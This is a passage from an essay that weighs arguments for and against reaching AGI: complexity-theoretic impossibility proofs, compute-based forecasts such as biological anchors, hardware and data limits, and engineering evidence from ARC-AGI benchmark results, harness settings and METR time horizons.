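ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Landgrebe and Smith's thesis because its environments are unfamiliar, and GPT-6 Astra scored above 60% on it even with the standard harness. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long question a user types is such a sequence. They could reply to the ARC-AGI-3 result that each environment is a program with fixed rules, unlike an office. Results on office work are indeed less impressive, since GPT-6.2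 Astra was consistently right on fewer than two thirds of the questions about spreadsheets and reports. That is poor reliability for an employee, but it would be surprising from a machine that could not handle anything new. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that engineers cannot in practice reproduce human thought by machine learning. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation.

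They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect samples of human behaviour. Each sample consists of a situation and something that a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time.

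The program must beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With d = 2 and n = 100, the margin is 0.01 percentage points, so a success rate of 0.41% would be enough. The probability that Dr. Ingenia finds such a program may also shrink within the same limit.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

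Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If many attempts never produced a program that beat chance, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her fast method cannot exist.

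Results of this kind depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, names two. The first, P ≠ NP, is roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The second, which is stronger, is that some of these problems remain hard even for algorithms that can make random choices.

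Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that may look convincing but gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Why the theorem does not apply to people in particular

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the proof's assumptions about the data. Dr. Ingenia's samples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on those strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

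The proof uses nothing specific to people. When Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, the same reasoning implies that learning image recognition is intractable, although AlexNet learned it in 2012. The reasoning would even apply to learning to sort pictures into light and dark.

The hardest cases of a problem may be very unlike the case that matters. SAT, for example, is the problem of finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every set, but there is one for sets in which each condition involves only two variables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Learning methods can have built-in biases that suit such structure, as AlexNet's design suited photographs.

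Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's, because her data are perfect and real data are messy. But they also require her method to work for any source, which may be much harder than learning from people. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including a cipher whose output looks random. Guerzhoy replies that data that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the output, but neither could another person. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it.

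In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues that if no physical process could efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or the appearance of such beings on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument counts against the broader claim of van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-like cognition is intractable in itself. It does not affect the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

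### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that this statement is true, and that the human mind therefore cannot be a computer program. The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove this conditional claim too. To do better than the computer, a person would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system were a full description of that person's own mind, it would be far too complicated to check, and people often contradict themselves. An AGI also would not need to prove every truth of arithmetic, because people cannot.

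## The view that computing power is the limit

Other researchers think that the useful ideas in AI are mostly simple and often old, and that they started to work when computers became fast enough. On this view, a laboratory needs a general learning method and far more computation than was possible until recently, but it does not need to understand intelligence.

### Moravec's retina and Sutton's lesson

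Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work. He began with the retina because engineers already had programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec calculated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

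Moravec also blamed AI's disappointing results on a lack of computing power. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers mostly used the savings to buy more machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. He compared this to the brainpower of an insect. If he was right, programs such as the General Problem Solver were never tested on computers powerful enough to show whether their methods worked.

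Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that Moravec had ignored the training phase, according to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that reproduces part of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Training one of today's language models on 10 trillion tokens takes about 30 trillion times as much compute as producing one token with it afterwards.

Sutton makes the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay about the history of the field. He argues that researchers plan as if the available compute were constant, although it grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. They therefore build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method that uses more compute.

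In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much compute is added. He thinks the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down, so engineers should build only the methods that discover those contents.

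The methods that succeeded in Sutton's history were also ideas. He mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, a very general human insight about pictures that applies the same small detector at every position. His history is therefore better evidence about which ideas to look for than about whether AGI needs more of them. His argument also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper.

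### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers could soon put numbers on the benefit of more compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants the researchers chose to fit the results. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a laboratory with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text.

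Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many of each (3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10).

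| | Compute (FLOP) | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total, including 1.817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| A hundred times | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

An error of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−1.97, or about 14%. Ten times the compute raises this to 14.6%, and under the formula no amount of compute would raise it above 16.2%. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the removable error, so halving that error takes about fifty times the compute. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Genewein and colleagues report, a fiftyfold increase would take nearly three years.

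These improvements in prediction are small and very expensive. Laboratories paid for them because models with slightly lower error were much better at translating, programming and answering questions, but the formula does not explain this or predict which ability will come next. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and mention cases in which simple ones fail.

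### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formula describes how laboratories improved their models until about 2024. Since then they have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, this way in 2024. The model's scores on competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering, but each gain of the same size required multiplying the compute.

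*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) counts this change as one of only two breaks in AI's long-run trends. The other came around 2010, when the compute used in the largest training runs began to grow faster. xAI's charts from the July 2025 launch of its Grok 4 model showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into learning to predict text.

Compute can replace skill in this kind of training when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.4% of the time, and a checking program can pick it out. This method doesn't work for business plans, because it may take years to find out which of a hundred plans was best.

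The older formula has no term for any of this, so it can no longer predict what a finished system will do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to look for a replacement. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computing power increases. The level at which it flattens depends on the training method, so a laboratory with a poor method would not catch up by buying more chips.

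### A human lifetime and a training run

Joseph Carlsmith tried to improve on estimates like Moravec's in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. According to figures that Cotra takes from his report in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

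Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at the central estimate a person's brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. Grok 4 stores far more facts than any thirty-year-old, but it is not AGI by the stricter definitions.

The brain estimate may be too low. A brain would need to do 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second to match Grok 4's training total by age thirty, which is five times the top of the range from counting signals. This is possible if important calculations happen inside neurons as well as between them. At 10²¹ FLOP a second, the lifetime total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than the largest training runs have used.

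If the estimate is about right, present machines have enough compute but lack a better way of learning. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words, or roughly 400 million tokens, in thirty years. Chinchilla, a modest model by later standards, was trained on more than 3,000 times as many. According to the corrected formula, training on only 400 million tokens would add about 1.5 to the error, for a total of at least 3.3 even if the network were infinitely large, so more compute would not make up for the lack of data.

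This calculation applies the formula well outside the range of the original experiments. It also leaves out what people learn by looking and doing, and what a network could gain by reading the same text several times. Evolution gave people a head start by shaping the brain's layout and its rules for learning. But the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ synapses individually, so much of what evolution supplied must be a good way to learn. The comparison therefore supports those who want a new learning method, such as Chollet, more than those who only want more chips.

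### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra used similar comparisons in a forecast for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Her subject was transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by whether it matches people's abilities, so it is not quite the same as AGI. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a laboratory could afford that much.

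Nobody knew the right comparison, so she used six. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

| Biological anchor | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's learning, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 30 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
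| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. For the brain-sized networks, she multiplies the compute for each second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP, by the number of seconds needed to tell whether a change helped, and then by the number of such periods that training requires. With feedback every 30 seconds and 3 × 10¹⁴ periods, the product is about 10³² FLOP, which matches the second row. Those periods add up to about 300 million years of experience. The estimate is so high because she assumes that a brain-sized network would learn as slowly as the networks of 2020 did.

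The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a very long search that produced intelligence without a theory of it. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that each had, on average, the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. At a few thousand FLOP a second for each animal, the total over the several hundred million years since the first neurons is 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is 200 trillion times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. At fourfold yearly growth, training runs would reach it in about 24 years, but most of this growth comes from higher spending, and no economy is large enough to sustain that for so long. The anchor is useful mainly as an upper limit, since engineers can presumably search more efficiently than evolution did.

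Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP, but her figure for a single lifetime is 10,000 times higher. She raised it partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that she based her penalty of roughly 300 for this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although learning methods changed greatly between 2000 and 2020. If the penalty is right anyway, it raises the lifetime figure from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 has already passed.

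Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In a 2026 review, Alexander found that she was nearly right about spending and the price of compute. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow 600-fold at her forecast rate and 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

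She had taken her rate mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Alexander attributes the error to methods improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's. But Genewein and colleagues report threefold yearly gains even for AlexNet, so the study may also have underestimated progress on its own task.

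A later version of her model, using the measured growth rates, predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what people in the field now expect, but the match does not confirm the model, because the same trends shaped their expectations. The model's central assumption, that enough compute of the right kind will produce a transformative system, remains untested. The original forecast treated compute as the main bottleneck and went wrong mainly by underestimating how much methods would improve. Those gains came mostly from many small improvements, which also fits poorly with the view that AGI depends on a new theory.

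### Chips, memory, power, data and money

Even if compute is what AGI needs, there may not be enough of it. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. Electric power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, followed by chip production at 9 × 10²⁹ and data at 2 × 10³⁰. The power limit is still about 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

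Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed and uses 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power about 700,000 of them. They could repeat Grok 4's training in about six weeks at a fifth of full speed. The supply of such chips depends on a few factories that make the fast memory beside the processor and package the two together.

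Memory limits speed as well as supply. To produce one token with a model that has 100 billion weights, a chip has to read all of them. At one byte each, reading them takes an H200 about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.2. The processor is therefore idle 99% of the time unless it serves many users at once, reusing each weight for all of them.

Text is running short too. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens and that models will have used them all between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that would support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Reinforcement learning may relieve the shortage, because the model generates its own data. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on such data could make the transition fairly smooth. This is more plausible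 for mathematics and programming than for work that no program can check.

Funding may become the limit before any physical constraint does. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's yearly output on one run, which is about $300 billion for the United States. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach her limit around 2033. Chip export controls and limits on data-centre permits could slow the growth sooner.

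Genewein and colleagues (2026) think growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least 2030, and they cite spending on gigawatt data centres as a reason to expect this. But they consider it equally possible that the present approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

### Whether hardware gains are ending

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for making language models run on cheaper hardware, believes that the limits are much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), he bases his argument on the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but every calculation needs numbers from memory, and larger memories are slower because the data have further to travel. Memory already takes up nearly all the area of a modern chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but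 the memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough.

Dettmers thinks AI chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that can each improve performance only once, such as faster memory and units built for multiplying matrices. They have also cut the bits used for each number from 32 to 16, then to 8 and to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 and 1, and Dettmers argues from his own research on number formats that going below 4 brings trade-offs and no clear gain. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

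The end of hardware gains would be serious because steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, as the scaling formula also implies. Until recently, Dettmers says, better chips offset much of this growth, so the cost of steady progress rose steadily. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and in December 2025 he estimated that scaling had one or two years left. He does not expect new ideas to help much, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and thinks that most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones.

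Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, published a reply within days. Fu is also a vice president of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more from the same hardware, because leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed and finished models often reach less than 10%. It adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 new chips had yet to show results. The two men debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the resources needed to move data and Fu stressed the performance that engineers leave unused.

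Fu's reply shows that there is some room for improvement, but not much. Raising hardware use from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which is about fourteen months' growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. Full use is also impossible, partly for the reason Dettmers gives. Fu and Dettmers disagree more about when the limit will arrive than about whether there is one.

The claim that chips stopped improving in 2018 conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' figure of 1.5-fold yearly gains per dollar over six decades, which would amount to a factor of about 25 between 2018 and 2026. They may disagree partly about what counts as improvement, since Dettmers treats many of the recent gains as tricks that nobody can repeat. Those tricks still helped train better models, and chipmakers may find others. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that progress did not plateau in the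 first of Dettmers's two years, although they do not separate the effect of more compute from that of better training.

Dettmers's conclusion that AGI will never happen also depends on his definition, which requires an AGI to do physical work as well as cognitive work. He argues that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. A system that matched people only at cognitive tasks would not count as AGI. He takes such systems seriously, though, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

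Dettmers suggests that digital computers are approaching the same kind of physical limit as brains, which could not have grown larger because a pregnant woman could not have eaten enough to fuel both her own and her baby's. But if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a brain does as much calculation on about 20 watts as an H200 does on 700, so physics allows machines at least 35 times as efficient as that chip, although nobody knows how to manufacture one.

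## The view that the remaining gaps are engineering work

Many people who build AI systems expect to reach AGI with methods that already exist. They agree that present systems have serious gaps, but expect to close them with better training data, better software and a lot of testing. In their view, AGI requires neither a theory of intelligence nor a new way of learning.

### What counts as engineering

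Engineering here means improving a system with methods already shown to work. Much of this work goes into training material. A laboratory that wants a model to keep accounts builds a practice environment, such as a simulated office with invoices, ledgers and a program that checks the totals, and trains the model there by reinforcement learning. Other engineers work on the harness or on infrastructure, including the software that keeps 100,000 chips working together and the connections that let a model use a company's files and email.

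Engineers can also change the environment a model works in. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) point out that most websites are designed for people, who tolerate out-of-date prices and search results that change between visits. They describe a purchasing task with six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time, and at 80% per step the figure falls to 26%. They recommend building stable services whose answers a program can verify. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so the recommendation suits their employer, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

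A gap is an engineering problem if continued engineering keeps narrowing it, but closing it requires a missing principle if progress stops well below human performance regardless of effort. The boundary between the two shifts over time. For example, the training method behind o1 was a breakthrough in 2024 and is now routine.

### Brockman's estimate and Karpathy's nines

R&D World reports that when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was asked in 2026 how close AGI was, he answered, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." He expects AGI within a couple of years. He thinks its abilities will still be uneven, but that even its weakest performance will be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He says recent models went from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. One of his engineers could not get an earlier model to do low-level systems programming,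 but a later one took a design document, wrote the program, added monitoring, and measured and improved the program's speed until it was what the engineer wanted.

Brockman also argues that improvements compound. A model that learned more from text makes fewer mistakes when it starts practising, so reinforcement learning goes faster. Developers can also train models to use techniques that began in the harness. For example, users once had to tell language models to reason step by step, but developers now train them to do it.

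Engineering has already overcome several supposed limits. In November 2025, the essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem about networks of points and lines.

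Marcus replies that people have told him for 25 years that a little more data would fix the problem next year. In a lecture quoted by R&D World, he says that models still fail when a task differs from their training, a problem he first reported in 1998. The 2025 essay adds that the training data for many jobs do not exist. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, and governments and companies negotiate in private. A practice environment could simulate a therapy session, but someone would have to know how a real patient would respond.

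Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, agrees with Brockman about the kind of work that remains but thinks it will take about a decade. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the problems are difficult but can be solved. He expects slow progress because of what he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

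Long tasks require each step to be very reliable. A task with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, 90% of the time at 99.9%, and 99% of the time at 99.99%. Brockman's percentage is hard to compare with these figures because he gave no scale for it. If it means that a model can do 80% of tasks, it could be true of a system that is less than 90% reliable.

### Novel problems

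Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how he defines intelligence. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, such as "every coloured cell falls until it hits something". The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

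Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years after its release in 2019. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% in December 2024, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with rules that interact or depend on context. ARC Prize tested its candidate puzzles on 400 people to make sure humans could solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition, which strictly limited computing power, scored 24%. The winning team generated many artificial puzzles for training and built on an earlier system that kept training on the examples in each test puzzle. By December the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly criticised and revised another model's answers reached 54%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% seven months later.

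ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that have no instructions, so players have to press buttons to find out what they do. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test scores efficiency by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squaring the result. A machine that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the human doesn't raise the score above 100%. At launch, the human used for comparison was the second best of ten first-time players, so most people would also score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

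The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, all with the standard harness.

That harness gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI found in July that the harness deleted a model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a list of its moves and a few short notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that replaces an overlong record with a summary. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote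 a sixth as much text.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, on games that it does not publish. The model can spend more or less effort on reasoning before each action, and the scores at each level were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
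| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the provider's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with that harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Most of what the standard test had measured as a failure to solve new problems was therefore a failure to remember earlier attempts. Ordinary software fixed this, and the better runs were also cheaper.

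TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution, though. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%. On the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a larger gain than Astra got from the better harness. OpenAI has not said how much of the model's improvement came from more compute, more practice in similar games or a new method.

ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. But Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did this by writing down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented and planning with them. When testers also let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for fighting guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to the combination of networks and symbols that Marcus has asked for, and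 it includes a crude version of LeCun's world model, yet it didn't require redesigning the network.

Developers outside the large laboratories have reported similar gains. Strands Agents, a harness software project, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a general-purpose harness that lets the model read and write files. This is the developers' own figure, and developers can adjust a harness to games they have seen. The Decoder describes an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness people had written for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

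Developers could also train a model on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness. In a game built from common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type.

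For self-contained problems with fixed rules, the evidence now favours the engineering view. ARC Prize does not treat success on its benchmark as proof of AGI, because every game has a definite goal and behaves the same way each time. The first scores on a new format, before any developer can practise for it, would be more informative. Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3. If the scores of Astra's successors fall as sharply each time the format changes, laboratories are solving one type of problem at a time and still lack whatever lets a person move between them. If the drops get smaller, they probably need only more engineering.

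### Reliability

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a success rate of one half. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

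A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also reports the horizon for 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The model could therefore sometimes do half a day's work, but even by the weak standard of 80% success, it was dependable only for jobs that take less than half an hour.

METR's curve has the form

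p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give b ≈ 0.58. Putting this value back into the formula gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The last figure is far outside anything METR can measure, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to spoil it, but it gives an idea of how much work Karpathy's nines might involve.

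The shape of the curve also gives a clue to why models fail. If a model made random slips at a constant rate, as in Ding and Wang's purchasing example, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured value was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 was failing many short tasks while completing much longer ones, so length alone does not explain its failures. Some kinds of task must have been harder for it than for people.

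Repeated attempts and a reliable check can correct random errors, but they don't help with a task that the model gets wrong every time. A laboratory has to identify those tasks and build training material for each, which is slow but still engineering.

The newest models' scores show how much remains to be done. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on questions about spreadsheets and reports, which required five correct attempts out of five. If the questions were all equally hard, that would mean a success rate of 91% per attempt, which is Karpathy's first nine. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

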